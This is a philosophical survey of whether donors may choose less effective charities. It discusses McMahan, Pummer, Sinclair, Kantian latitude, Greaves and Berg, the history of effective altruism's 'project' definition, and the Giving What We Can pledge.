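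Muñoz's main objection is about risk. Suppose you can either give Alan a 99% chance of being saved, or pick two people at random from ten billion and give them a 99% chance of both being saved. Pummer thinks there is more reason to choose the second option. But before the draw, that option raises each person's chance of being saved by only about one in five billion, while the first raises Alan's by 99 percentage points. Some philosophers would help Alan, because they hold that we should compare what each individual stands to gain at the time of the choice, and that no number of people's tiny gains can outweigh one person's very large gain.

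Many effective charities work by slightly reducing a risk for a large number of people. A charity that hands out malaria nets may be almost certain to save lives while giving each child only a small extra chance of survival. On the view that favours Alan, a donor might have to prefer an operation that will save one identified child to nets that will save two children nobody can identify. But this view does little to justify supporting the lawyer's food bank, since a meal is also a small benefit to each guest, and a small chance of escaping death from malaria may well be worth more to a child than a meal.

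## The permissive view: where to give is up to the donor

McMahan observes that most people think donors may give to whichever charity they like, for whatever reason. Many would admire a gift for research on a rare and fairly mild disease as much as one for research on a common and devastating disease. Defenders of this attitude have to explain how the lawyer at the food bank differs from a rescuer who carries a bird out of a fire and leaves a child behind. McMahan, who counts himself an advocate of effective altruism, has worked out one explanation in detail and tests it on a donor few people would readily defend.

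Leona Helmsley, an American hotel owner, left an estate worth between $3 billion and $8 billion. She left $12 million to her dog, later reduced to $2 million. Nearly all the rest went to a charitable trust whose mission statement put the care of dogs first and left any other purposes to the trustee. An earlier version had also listed medical care for poor people, especially children, but Helmsley deleted that clause.

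### How much of it was hers

When a journalist asked about the bequest, McMahan said that leaving millions to one pet showed contempt for the poor, but that helping dogs in general was not frivolous. He was thinking of the many strays that would otherwise starve, fall ill or be killed by cars. He later called this answer naive because he had not compared helping dogs with using the same billions to save a very large number of people.

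His defence of Helmsley covers only part of her money. He thinks she legally owned far more than anyone could be morally justified in owning. In his view, she had no moral claim to the excess and had to give it up, so her wishes about where it went did not count. He thinks resources to which nobody has a claim should by default be used to do the most good possible, perhaps with some priority for the worst off. He doesn't argue for this view of property in the chapter, and a libertarian would reject it.

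The rest was morally hers, and McMahan supposes that she could have left it to rich relatives or burned it. On that assumption, giving it to dogs was better than duty required. So the permission he goes on to defend would probably have covered only a small share of the Helmsley fortune. It applies much better to someone giving away $1,000 of her salary.

### Choosing first and paying afterwards

In Kagan's original case, the rescuer has already taken the risk by the time she finds the child and the bird. In McMahan's version, the building is large, with the child near one entrance and the bird near another, and it will collapse before anyone can go in twice. The rescuer can go in near the child, go in near the bird, or stay outside.

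Suppose she loves birds and goes in to save the bird. McMahan's explanation of why the original rescuer acted wrongly doesn't apply to her. While she was outside, saving the child would have meant risking her life, which nobody was required to do. Once she was inside, she could no longer reach the child. Kagan had written that a rescuer who *decides* to take the risk should save the child, but McMahan replies that the risk remains until the rescuer has actually run it.

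Donors are like the rescuer outside the building with two entrances. They choose a charity before they pay, so each possible gift still has its full cost when they choose. According to McMahan, if donors may refuse to pay that cost for the people the better charity would help, helping those people never later becomes free and therefore a duty.

McMahan also points out that when a donor switches to a more effective charity, those the first charity would have helped lose out. Nobody is worse off if Parfit's rescuer saves both arms, but if Helmsley had paid for children's clinics instead, the dogs would have gone without her help. This makes her choice less perverse than saving only one arm, but it can't justify the choice by itself. McMahan imagines a rescuer who has already made the sacrifice needed to save one of A's arms and finds that he could instead save both of B's. He thinks the rescuer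 should save B's arms, even though A would then lose one.

So the argument depends mostly on the donor choosing before paying. Pummer's Arm Donor case directly challenges this, because the rescuer there also chooses before losing anything. Someone who still thinks it wrong to save the one instead of the hundred will conclude that the order doesn't matter.

McMahan partly agrees. He finds it odd that a duty to save a child could depend on which door the child is near, and counterintuitive that the rescuer may go in to save the bird when the other door is no more dangerous. He also worries that the argument permits too much. Suppose you can defend a stranger from an attacker in two ways, both requiring so great a sacrifice that you may refuse, and only one injures the attacker. The argument seems to permit you to choose that one. It also seems to permit prospective parents, who need not have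 a child at all, to give a child a worse life when a better one would require no greater sacrifice from them. McMahan suggests that these acts, and saving the bird, might be wrong without being impermissible. He had proposed the same uncertain category for the racist rescuer.

He also suggests that effective altruists should argue that less of our giving is optional than we think. The forum writer kbog (2018), in *The Ethics of Giving Part Three*, considers this the obvious reply and complains that McMahan hardly discusses it. If keeping the money is wrong too, we no longer need to explain how a more generous act could be worse than a selfish one. But this reply raises the demandingness objection again, and a commenter noted that few philosophers accept such a demanding morality.

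The argument from order also applies to donor-advised funds, which many Americans use. A donor gives the money away irrevocably and later recommends which charities should have it. When she makes the recommendation, she has already given up the money, so she is like someone inside the building. Her fondness for one cause excuses her no more than a fondness for birds would excuse that person. The same reasoning applies to a foundation's trustees, who never had to give up the money. On McMahan's argument, Helmsley may therefore have had more freedom with the portion that was morally hers than her trustees have when the mission statement leaves the choice to them.

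### Is there a default duty to do the most good?

McMahan accepts that helping is optional because of the personal sacrifice it requires. Sinclair (2018) rejects this in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?* He calls Horton and Pummer's approach half-hearted non-consequentialism because they reject the strict utilitarian's conclusion that we must always do the most good, but keep it as a presumption that people may depart from, mainly when the sacrifice would be too great. If permissions work this way, the conditional duty follows. When two gifts require the same sacrifice, that sacrifice gives the donor no permission to choose the worse one, so the presumption applies.

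A thoroughgoing non-consequentialist, in Sinclair's sense, never adopts the presumption. On this view, morality consists of duties and the claims people have on one another. Some acts of help satisfy a claim, while others are generous extras that need not do as much good as possible. The lawyer therefore doesn't need an excuse for failing to do C. Her critic must first show that someone had a claim to her help and that she ignored it. If nobody had such a claim, she wrongs no one by spending Saturday at the food bank, just as she would wrong no one by reading a novel.

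Sinclair allows that one might base the conditional duty on claims instead. The duty would then depend on the disputed assumption that individuals have extensive duties to rescue others. It would not govern generosity that goes beyond anyone's claims, and it might not always favour the larger group, because claims belong to separate people.

Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, offer a principle meant to be acceptable even to someone with this outlook. Their broader principle, Costless Good, would explain the verdict in Arm Donor: it is wrong to incur a cost to promote a good when one could incur the same cost to promote a greater good. They recognise that this is controversial, so they add a narrower principle, Costless Aid, which has two parts:

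- A person has a claim to aid if she is badly enough off and one can benefit her enough.
- It is wrong to incur a cost to satisfy one set of claims when one could satisfy a weightier set at the same cost.

Costless Aid does not assume that we must maximise the good. It doesn't require anyone to choose the better of two gifts to people who are already comfortable, since neither group has a claim. But a donor violates Costless Aid by funding one cataract operation when the same money would pay for ten, provided that ten such claims outweigh one.

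Non-consequentialists who doubt that numbers count would still dispute that proviso. The principle also has a gap. Read literally, it makes a gift to a weak malaria charity wrong but not a gift to an opera house, because the opera donor isn't satisfying any claims. Horton and Pummer could close the gap by treating "no claims" as the lightest set of claims. But they would then be telling the opera donor that her gift is wrong because of people she had never set out to help, and verdicts like that make others suspect a hidden duty to maximise.

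In a later paper, *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, Sinclair considers whether distant strangers have such claims at all. The paper responds to *The Rules of Rescue*, where Pummer describes a hiker whose phone shows a stranger in the path of a boulder. For a small payment, the hiker can tap a button to move a bulldozer into the boulder's way. Pummer argues that it makes no difference whether the stranger is ten feet or a thousand miles away, or whether the phone shows a live video.

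Sinclair agrees that neither distance nor vividness matters in itself, but he thinks they are evidence of whether someone has taken in a particular person's plight. In one example, George dials a wrong number and reaches Roman, who collapses during the call. Roman is in another state and George can't see him, yet hanging up without calling an ambulance would be as bad as leaving a child to drown in a pond. In another example, a cyclist rides past a school on her way to work and doesn't notice a small child who has slipped through a broken gate and is about to fall into the river. She has warned the authorities about the gate for years, and she could have saved the child had she been looking, but her failure is not like that of someone who watches a child drown. Sinclair argues that walking away from a person whose plight you have taken in normally denies that person basic recognition, and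 the cyclist hasn't denied anyone that recognition. He thinks most people who don't give are in her position, because they know about global poverty in general but not about the individuals they could save.

One might object that failing to notice can itself be wrong, as when a neglectful father doesn't check on his child in the bath. Sinclair answers that we expect parents to watch their own children, and that we can't assume a similar duty towards every stranger without begging the question. This is fair, but the donor here has read about both charities and knows roughly how many people each would save, so she has paid more attention than the cyclist. It would also be strange if a photograph of one named child could create a duty that an accurate figure for a hundred children could not. Sinclair allows that ignoring the distant poor may be a wrong of some other kind, but concludes that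 Pummer can't show that it resembles the pond case without relying on deeper moral theory.

### A duty that leaves room for choice

An older tradition holds that we have a duty to help others but lets us decide whom to help and how. The classic statement of this view is in Immanuel Kant's *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Kant argued that we must make other people's happiness one of our own ends, but that this duty is wide, meaning that it doesn't specify exactly what we must do or how much. He also thought that we can wish everybody well equally but may do far more for those close to us.

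Richard Christian applies this idea to effectiveness in *Should You Give to Beggars?* (2016), published in the journal *Think*. He is replying to Ole Martin Moen, who argued in *Should We Give Money to Beggars?* (2014) that we should not, since a beggar in a rich country is well off by global standards and the same pound could help to save a starving child. Christian imagines a traveller who comes home from Kyrgyzstan fond of its people and gives all her spare income to a charity that educates young women there. The money could do more good elsewhere, but Christian thinks she does nothing wrong, because her duty is to assist the needy and she is doing so.

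In a second example, which Christian credits to John O'Neill, you are hurrying to a meeting where you expect to raise enough money to save a hundred lives. You pass a drowning child, and if you stop, you will miss your only chance to raise the money. Christian thinks you must stop. If he is right, we sometimes have a duty to do less good than we could. A commenter objected that we react this way because a real pitch might fail and you can usually reschedule a meeting. The commenter added that if stopping meant a hundred children would certainly die, it would be the shocking choice.

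Christian does not leave every choice to the donor. He thinks that walking past a beggar degrades her and dishonours human fellowship, so giving to her is a duty. He argues that we should honour fellowship rather than maximise it. Similarly, someone willing to sacrifice any friendship to increase the total number of friendships would end up with no friends. The lawyer can use little of this argument. She doesn't turn away from anyone who has asked her for help if she spends Saturday at the office, and Christian's point about fellowship concerns how she should treat people she meets, whichever charity she supports.

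The Kyrgyz example supports her view better, but it is a favourable case because the traveller gives away everything she can spare, and it is hard to find fault with someone so generous. Kant is also less lenient than people often assume. He wrote that latitude doesn't permit exceptions to a duty and only lets us limit one duty by another, as when love of our parents limits love of our neighbours in general. A donor who prefers a charity for its logo can't justify the choice this way, because no second duty is involved.

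Suppose two charities educate young women in Kyrgyzstan, and one teaches ten times as many for the same money. The traveller's affection for the country is a reason to choose the one that teaches more. If she knowingly picks the other, it is doubtful that the women's education is really her end, since she would hardly pay ten times too much for her own education. Donors' freedom to choose their ends doesn't obviously allow them to pursue those ends in a much less effective way.

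### What a ranking assumes about the next gift

So far, the donor has known which charity does more good. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept that people who give should give effectively, but argue that the usual rankings can't compare all charities. When they wrote, GiveWell recommended nine charities, and another evaluator, The Life You Can Save, recommended 25. To produce such a list, an evaluator works out what past donations achieved per dollar and assumes that the next dollar will do about as much. Côté and Steuwer call this method myopic marginalism. It suits malaria nets, because each extra net does roughly what the previous one did.

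Measuring people by what each one adds fails when a benefit appears only after enough of them contribute. If a boulder takes two people to lift, the first to arrive achieves nothing and the second seems to achieve everything. A farmer who judged by the first would see no reason to hire anyone. A fairer measure is the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds across every possible order of arrival. Here it gives each person (0 + 1) ÷ 2, or half the credit for lifting the boulder. But the farmer can calculate it only because she knows that the job takes two.

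Charities that fight oppressive customs face the same problem without that knowledge. Female genital mutilation persists partly because men in some communities refuse to marry women who have not undergone it. The first families to give it up therefore harm their daughters' marriage prospects, but once enough have done so, the rest no longer have that reason to continue. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years, then ended within a generation. Judged by its past results, a campaign looks like a waste of money until it reaches the tipping point, but the gift that gets it there does an enormous amount of good.

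Suppose ending a custom is worth a million units of good. If the decisive gift is equally likely to be any of the next 10,000, each gift has an expected value of 100 units. If it is equally likely to be any of the next million, each has an expected value of 1 unit. A donor could therefore compare the campaign with malaria nets, even though its benefit comes all at once, if she had a good estimate of how many gifts it would take. But nobody knows how many it would take, and past campaigns are too few and too varied to show it.

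Côté and Steuwer agree that a cautious donor may reasonably prefer the charity with better evidence, but they deny that reason requires it. They point out that if everyone always chooses this way, money will go to health and income and never to liberty or justice. They conclude that a donor may choose either kind of charity, though she should still look for a campaign that is well organised and open about its results, with a plausible plan. They do not defend gifts to wealthy universities, churches in rich communities or the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, because nothing about those gifts is especially hard to measure.

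Even a gift to a top-ranked charity can have no effect. In *The hidden zero problem*, Budolfson and Spears (2019) calculate a gift's effect by multiplying several factors, including how much the charity's activity grows with its budget and how much its budget grows with the gift. If a large funder always fills whatever gap remains, the gift doesn't increase the budget, so its effect is zero. This is a reason to check before giving, though, and the weaker charity might have the same problem.

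Lim thinks in *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity* that some donors whom effective altruists criticise have made no mistake about the facts. Many effective altruists say their approach is open to different moral views, causes and kinds of evidence. If they mean it, Lim argues, they can't call supporters of guide dogs or Make-A-Wish misguided just because other charities save more lives or sight per dollar. Those supporters may value different things.

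### Three gifts compared

These arguments excuse different gifts. In the table, the donor has not yet paid, she knows everything there is to know about the charities, and she isn't attached to either blindness charity. "No" means only that the argument doesn't excuse her gift.

| Reason for leaving the choice to the donor | A blindness charity a tenth as effective as another | A hospice that nursed her mother, instead of malaria nets | A campaign against child marriage, instead of malaria nets |
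|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses before she pays (McMahan) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switching would cost her a cause she cares about | No | Yes, if the loss is great enough | Only if she cares about it that much |
| Nobody has a claim on her gift (Sinclair) | Yes, if true | Yes, if true | Yes, if true |
| Beneficence leaves latitude | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can compare the next gift (Côté and Steuwer) | No | No | Yes |
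| She values different things (Lim) | No | Possibly | Possibly |

The donor in the first column is the hardest test for the permissive view. She cares only about blindness, knows her money could restore sight to ten people, and restores it to one for no reason. McMahan's argument from order excuses her just as it excuses the hospice donor, which is a good reason to doubt that order can settle the matter. Anyone who defends her another way has to say that blind people who could be cured cheaply have no claim on someone who has already decided to pay for cures, or that ten of their claims weigh no more than one.

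The hospice donor has a much better case, because gratitude to the people who cared for her mother is the kind of moral reason that Kant allowed to limit a general duty. The lawyer's case falls between the two. She doesn't owe the food bank anything, but if it is part of her life in the town, latitude covers her choice to help hungry neighbours instead of strangers abroad. It less clearly covers volunteering in person if donating her pay would feed many more of them.

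## Effective altruism: a duty or a chosen project?

Effective altruists compare charities more carefully than most donors do, but they disagree about whether the lawyer acts wrongly at the food bank. Some believe that people have a duty to do as much good as they can, while others see helping effectively as an opportunity nobody is obliged to take. The definition that most of the movement's leaders have endorsed describes effective altruism as a project and is neutral on whether anyone has a duty to pursue it.

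### From a pledge to a definition

Effective altruism "began with a pledge", according to *Consider a giving pledge*, a page on the movement's website. A few dozen people met in a house, and each took the Giving What We Can pledge to give a tenth or more of their income to highly effective charities for life. The earliest wording that *GWWC Pledge History* found in the Internet Archive dates from July 2011. In it, members recognised that they could do a lot of good in the developing world, and promised at least a tenth of their earnings until retirement to "whichever organizations can most effectively use it to fight poverty in developing countries". They did not say that they were obliged to make this promise, or that people who gave less, or gave to less effective charities, did wrong.

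On 3 December 2011, seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the term "effective altruism" as the movement's name. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, recounts this in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). The group adopted no official definition, and over the next few years people explained the term in different ways.

The disagreement about duty became public in 2013. On 20 August, GiveWell published *Excited altruism* by Holden Karnofsky, who had started the organization with Elie Hassenfeld. Critics had worried that effective altruists suppress their passions and choose causes by calculation. Karnofsky replied that effective altruism *was* his passion, and that he would struggle to stay interested in a cause if he thought he could do more good by switching to another. He also denied having sacrificed anything. He and Hassenfeld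 had left finance for work they found more interesting, and the pay cuts had hardly affected how they lived. He hoped more people would ask how to do the most good out of excitement instead of guilt and obligation.

A commenter asked Karnofsky what he would do if he woke up passionate about helping in a soup kitchen and with little passion left for GiveWell. Karnofsky found the question hard to engage with, but said that the choice would be difficult and that he might well pick the soup kitchen. In his 2015 book *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer asked why the decision would be tough if passion were all that mattered. He suggested that Karnofsky was also listening to reason, as he should. *Excited vs. obligatory altruism*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, quotes Singer's passage at length.

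Singer's reply shows that Karnofsky saw a strong reason to stay at GiveWell, but not that he would have a duty to stay. People often agonise over two jobs even when they know that either choice is morally permissible.

Julia Galef, in *Are you motivated by obligation, or opportunity?*, describes the two camps and credits their names to Luke Muehlhauser, another writer in the movement. The obligation camp relies on Singer's pond argument. People in the opportunity camp say they like helping strangers, especially when they find a promising way to do it, but are not obliged to. Their opponents reply that this does not answer the pond argument. Everyone in the opportunity camp accepts a duty not to steal or murder, so they need to explain why there is no duty to give up a few luxuries to save a life. Galef reports one response, that the world contains millions of drowning children rather than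 just one, and it is less clear that we would have to keep jumping in until we had ruined everything we own.

Galef treats it as an empirical question whether people do more good when they see helping as an obligation or as an opportunity. A sense of obligation can lead to burnout, but it also gets people to do unexciting things like picking up their litter and waiting their turn. Her impression was that thoughtful groups trying to help the world tend to move from obligation towards opportunity.

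What motivates people to give is separate from what morality requires of them. The forum entry mentions Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist who is moved by a sense of duty, although he thinks there is ultimately no reason to be altruistic beyond personal inclination. Someone else could believe that giving is a duty and do it cheerfully. Nate Soares rejected both slogans in *Altruistic motivations* (2015). He thought guilt was a poor motivator, but "exciting opportunity" seemed false to him when lives were at stake.

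Pummer's 2014 blog post about the two lakes was, by contrast, about what morality requires. When the post reached the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had at first shared his reaction to the lakes came to doubt it. The commenter suspected that staying outside Kagan's burning building seems permissible partly because you don't know there is a child inside, and that once you know, perhaps you must save her. Pummer did not mean the conditional duty to excuse people from giving more. He suspected that few people give enough for further giving to be optional, and doubted that he did himself.

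Giving What We Can changed its pledge twice at about this time. In the first half of 2014 it replaced the pledge's aim of fighting poverty with that of helping people in developing countries, "now and in the years to come". Around the end of the year it removed the reference to developing countries, so members could give to any cause. The second change was very controversial because some people feared it would dilute what the organisation stood for. It also left effectiveness as almost the only condition on where members promised to give.

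MacAskill (2017), in *Effective Altruism*, gave the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of effective altruism as the project of using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the results. He compared it to science, which is also a project rather than a set of claims about the world. A chemist can think chemistry is important without thinking that people who don't take it up are doing something wrong.

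### The case for calling it a project

MacAskill's 2019 chapter gives the fullest defence of this definition. He divides effective altruism into an intellectual project, finding out how to do the most good with given resources, and a practical one, using the findings to try to improve the world. As a working assumption, he takes "good" in both projects to mean well-being, with everyone's counting equally. Effective altruists try to do the most good with whatever resources they devote to the project, but they choose how much to devote. A lawyer who reserves her Saturdays for the food bank could therefore be an effective altruist with the rest of her time and money.

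His main argument is that people with very different moral views can share a project. Almost any plausible view gives us some reason to promote well-being, so a Kantian, a utilitarian and a Christian who tithes can all want to know which charities do it best. They would not all agree on how much people must give, especially if one rule had to cover people with very different incomes. Singer's 2015 summary, that "living a fully ethical life involves doing the most good we can", would exclude many of them.

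MacAskill thinks the case for leaving a *conditional* duty out of the definition of effective altruism is weaker, but he leaves it out too. On some reasonable views, someone who is permitted to do no good is also permitted to aim for less good than she could do. Those who reject such views still have to decide where the duty stops. MacAskill asks whether a donor acts wrongly if she has already spent most of what she has on doing good and now wants to give a little to a less effective charity that is dear to her. A definition that implied she does would commit the movement to a controversial answer.

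There is also a practical argument for presenting giving as an opportunity. Giving What We Can tried presenting its pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity, and found that the opportunity framing worked much better. MacAskill calls this evidence anecdotal, but suggests that the difference might explain why so many people began to take Singer's ideas seriously decades after he published them.

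These are good reasons for a movement to define itself broadly, but they don't show that the lawyer is allowed to go to the food bank. MacAskill acknowledges this when he compares defining the term to engineering. He wanted a concept that would be useful to the public, and was not describing a fundamental aspect of morality. Everybody can also have a duty to take up a project. Firefighting, for example, is a project, but that doesn't mean the person nearest the extinguisher is allowed to ignore a fire.

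The definition does change the meaning of "ought". Timmerman, in *Effective Altruism’s Underspecification Problem*, compares effective altruists who have only adopted a project to someone who becomes vegan without thinking it a duty. She ought not to eat cheese, in the sense that eating it would defeat her aim. If the lawyer has taken up the project of doing the most good with her free hours, she ought to choose C in this sense, and she fails by her own standard if she chooses B. If she has not taken up the project, this "ought" does not apply to her.

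Brian Berkey (2020), in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, asks which commitments are essential to being an effective altruist. According to the philosopher Amy Berg (2023) in *Why Ten Percent?*, he argues against the project view by pointing to how effective altruists talk about other people's gifts. Singer has repeatedly criticised the entertainment magnate David Geffen for giving millions to the Lincoln Center, a performing arts complex in New York, and MacAskill called it "absurd" to donate to less effective charities in his 2015 book, *Doing Good Better*. People are not criticised in this way for declining an optional project such as bowling. Berkey argues that if effective altruism is optional, then so is giving in the way its members recommend, and they have no grounds for calling other giving wrong.

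The argument works against Singer's criticism of Geffen, which Berg reads as a claim that the gift was wrong without qualification. But the project view still allows much criticism of donors. Many donors want their money to help as much as it can, and one can tell them they are mistaken about which charity does that. *Good judgment with numbers*, a forum reply to an article defending gifts to local homeless people, makes a similar kind of complaint when it objects to the inference that because some trade-offs are unclear, "you might as well be an ineffective altruist". One can object to that inference without believing in a duty to give well. The project view can't support criticism of a donor who knows the facts, doesn't aim to help as much as possible, and gives to the opera because she loves opera.

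Some people inside the movement think the drawbacks of neutrality outweigh its benefits. *Clarifying the core of Effective Altruism* argues that a shared belief in the importance of morality helps define the movement in practice, and that movements can fail by demanding too little as well as too much. Its author suspects that leaders' intuitions are a poor guide to what motivates people who are less altruistic by default.

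### What leaders and members believe

MacAskill relies heavily on a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders about how to define effective altruism. Members answered questions about duty in larger surveys in 2015 and 2017, and an informal Facebook poll included a similar question.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, 2015 | Should the definition include a sacrifice component? | No 80%, yes 12.5% |
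| Leaders, 2015 | Should the definition be normative? | No 70%, yes 20% |
| Members, 2015 (about 2,300 people) | Is effective altruism more an "opportunity" or an "obligation"? | Both 42%, opportunity 34%, obligation 21% |
| Facebook poll, 2015 (68 people) | Is it primarily an obligation or an opportunity? | Obligation 57%, opportunity 43% |
| Members, 2017 (1,843 people) | As for members in 2015, but without "both" as an answer | "Moral duty" or "obligation" 56.5%, opportunity 37.7% |

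"Normative" here means making a claim about what people ought to do. MacAskill does not say how many leaders answered, and Berg could not trace the survey. The percentages are consistent with 40 respondents.

Berg sees a stark disagreement between the leaders and the members, 63% of whom in 2015 thought of effective altruism as at least partly an obligation, but the two groups answered different questions. A leader can believe in a demanding duty to give and still want to keep it out of the definition. Singer believes in such a duty, and he is on MacAskill's list of people who formally endorsed the Centre's definition, which leaves it out. The leaders were saying how they wanted to describe the movement, so their answers are weak evidence of what they thought about duty.

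The apparent rise in "obligation" among members, from 21% to over 56%, is probably due mostly to the lack of a "both" option in 2017. If the same people had answered the two surveys with unchanged opinions, about 85% of those who first said "both" would have had to switch to "obligation" to produce this rise. But the two groups were not the same, and anyone could take part in 2017, so MacAskill calls the results only suggestive.

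No survey in the table covered ineffective giving. A respondent who chose "obligation" might have meant that people must give a lot, that they must give effectively, or both. The respondent might also have been describing how effective altruism feels to them. According to the forum entry, last edited in March 2022, data on the question were scarce.

### Strict about where, lax about how much

Berg thinks that effective altruists apply two very different standards. They are strict about *where* to give, holding that money should go where it does the most good, and a gift to an arts programme in a rich town clearly falls short. But they have mostly settled on 10% as *how much* to give, with little argument. MacAskill said in an interview that the figure is "totally arbitrary", although he thinks it achievable for most people and large enough to make a real difference. Berg considers six ways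 of justifying the contrast and finds none fully convincing.

One argument is that "as effective as possible" is a clear standard, while any amount of giving between nothing and everything is arbitrary. Berg replies that the standard is less clear than it sounds, since evaluators recommend several charities and disagree about causes. Nor is the amount arbitrary, at least for utilitarians, who made up 52.8% of those who answered the 2017 survey. They already hold that they should keep giving until another gift would hurt them as much as it helped anyone else.

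Another is the tactical argument that a movement demanding more than 10% would put people off. Berg finds little evidence either way, and notes that the philosopher Ben Sachs expects people to give more if asked for more.

The project view is her third candidate, and she thinks it undermines the 10% figure. If she took up pottery, she could make it her career or do it a few times a year, and neither would be wrong. If effective altruism is a project like pottery, 10% is not special, and someone could devote 1% or 75% of her income to it. A pledge creates a duty to keep one's word, but it doesn't explain why people should pledge 10%.

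Fourth, MacAskill suggests that effective altruists might reasonably concentrate on research into what works, because philosophers have neglected it compared with the question of how much to give. Berg objects that research does no good until somebody acts on it. Most people who have heard of effective altruism could give 10% without much hardship, but few could run a randomised trial. She sees the same shift of emphasis in longtermism, the part of the movement most concerned with the far future, whose leading books say little about how much anyone must sacrifice.

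The fifth candidate is Pummer's conditional duty, which would explain the contrast neatly. Berg worries that almost nobody would accept it. The thoroughgoing non-consequentialists Sinclair describes reject its presumption in favour of doing the most good, and most consequentialists reject its permission to do less.

The last is alienation. People who had to give away most of their income would lose touch with the things that make their lives their own. But Berg points out that *where* one gives can be alienating too. A mother whose child has had cancer may find it more alienating to give 10% of her income to controlling schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, than to give 20% to cancer research. Good parents often spend far more than a tenth of their income on their children without feeling alienated.

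Berg concludes that effective altruists should make the two standards match by raising the standard of generosity, because lowering the standard of effectiveness would abandon what is distinctive about the movement.

The contrast has a better defence than she allows, because one standard can produce both results. Suppose that people must do more good when it requires little sacrifice and may refuse when it requires a lot. A donor with no favourite cause gives $1,000 to a charity a tenth as effective as the best. The donor could do ten times as much good by changing the name on the cheque, which requires no sacrifice. To do the same amount of good by giving more to the original charity, the donor would have to find another $9,000. A rule that requires the switch but not the extra $9,000 applies the same standard to both choices. Pummer's principle is based on this idea, which doesn't depend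 on 10% or any other figure. But the defence works only if switching really does require little sacrifice from the donor.

### If the amount is optional, why not the cause?

Hilary Greaves, in *Being right on the money*, thinks switching charities is often a sacrifice for donors. She notices the same contrast as Berg and finds it understandable as marketing, since donors can do far more good by switching than by giving a bit more, and they mind switching less. But she says marketing strategy is quite different from "moral truth".

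Greaves gives ordinary examples in which insisting on the most effective charity seems churlish to her. A neighbour's child knocks on the door asking for £5 to sponsor a swim for Save the Children. A traveller who has talked to people in a refugee camp could give them something now, or keep quiet and save her money for a better charity. Someone who has lost a relative to cancer wants to support cancer research.

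She then asks what could make it permissible to keep most of one's income. The natural answer is that people may give extra weight to their own interests, projects, friends and family. Caring about refugees one has met is a personal project, and refusing the child at the door is at least slightly unpleasant. So if this extra weight allows people to keep some of their money, it should also allow them to give some to causes they have a good personal reason to support. Greaves accepts that we may still have to give *most* of our donations to the best charities.

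This argument's reach depends on how much the donor cares about the cause for its own sake. Suppose she may do less than the most good if ten times her personal loss from doing the most good is at least equal to the good she forgoes. Her money would do 100 units of good at the best charity, 1 at her favourite, and none if she kept it. If she would lose 10 by giving to the best charity instead of keeping the money, she may keep it, because ten times 10 is 100. If she would also lose 10 by giving to the best charity instead of her favourite, she may give to her favourite, since that forgoes only 99. But if she is only mildly fond of her favourite and would lose 2, ten times that is 20, less than the 99 she forgoes, so giving to it would be wrong even though keeping the money would not be.

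So Greaves is right about donors who would rather support their cause than spend the money on themselves, even setting aside the good it does. Leniency about how much to give extends to the choice of cause for them, but not for donors who give mainly because they want to help and have only a slight preference for one cause. The lawyer might be either kind of donor. If she would choose the food bank over a free afternoon simply for the company, the leniency that covers her leisure also covers her Saturday there, but if she goes mostly because people are hungry, her attachment to the place excuses much less.

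Greaves does not excuse giving at random. She argues that a donor who cares about cancer patients would not knowingly choose a cancer charity that does less with £1,000 than another does with £100. She compares checking which charity does more to getting several quotes before paying for building work, and calls donors who don't check irrational, "if not actually immoral". Her position here is close to that of Pummer, whose weak principle also applies when a donor has no personal reason for choosing the worse charity.

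Berkey argues in the opposite direction in another article, *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, which Berg summarises. He starts from McMahan's objection that a donor can escape Pummer's weak principle by slightly preferring guide dogs, which would leave effective altruists with much less to criticise than they suppose. Pummer's next strongest version avoids this problem because it also applies when the more effective gift requires a slightly greater sacrifice. But keeping one's money is also an act, and often much worse than giving it away at a slight sacrifice. Suppose that switching from guide dogs would bother a donor about as much as losing $50. If that loss is too small to excuse the less effective gift, it is also too small to excuse keeping $50 that would do a great deal of good elsewhere.

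The conditional duty therefore implies an unconditional one. Berkey concludes that effective altruists can't avoid "at least a fairly strong position on morality's demandingness". This should not trouble Pummer, who already thinks that most people should give more. But the argument undermines the position of anyone who wants to be strict about where people give without telling them that they have to give.

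Pummer has since proposed a compromise, which Berg calls "big altruism", for donors with a personal connection to a less effective cause. They may sometimes support that cause if they give enough to do as much good as the required amount would have done at the best charity. He uses 10% of income as a rough baseline, though he thinks the right figure for many people is considerably higher or lower. On that baseline, someone who gives to a charity half as effective as the best one would need to give 20%. If the charity were a tenth as effective, she would need to give her whole income, and Berg doubts that an arts charity would be even that effective. If C does 100 times as much good as B, the lawyer would need to spend 500 hours at the food bank to match five hours of C. If C does only three times as much good, she would need 15 hours, or three Saturdays. Berg also objects that a donor willing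 to give 20% could do twice as much good by giving all of it to the better charity.

### The pledge in 2026

Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give* page showed 10,574 people signed up to give at least 10% of their income as of June 2026. In February, its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* reported about 1,100 new pledges in 2025 and a goal of roughly 1,500 for the year ahead. Members still begin by recognising that they can do a significant amount of good, then promise that share of their income to the organisations that can do most with it to improve other people's lives. The promise lasts for life or until retirement, is not legally binding, and is "enforced solely by your own conscience". People who can no longer keep it can resign by filling in a form.

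According to *What organisations or charities ‘count’ towards a giving pledge?*, Giving What We Can lets members choose their charities as long as they sincerely believe that their choice is the most effective way to improve others' lives. If members also give for other reasons, such as a personal connection, it applauds their generosity but asks them not to count those gifts. *Does volunteering count towards my giving pledge?* calls volunteering wonderful but doesn't count it, because members have promised to give up part of their income.

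None of this implies that people outside the organisation do wrong. But Giving What We Can also has a broader aim, stated in its *2025 Impact evaluation*, of making effective and significant giving "a norm among those who can". People who fall short of a norm usually meet with some disapproval, even if nobody calls it a duty. *Moral Obligation and Moral Opportunity*, a forum post in favour of talking about opportunity, considers the objection that praising only those who do the best thing is the same social pressure described more gently. The post replies that the two feel very different to the people in a group, and that rewarding good behaviour works better than punishing bad behaviour.

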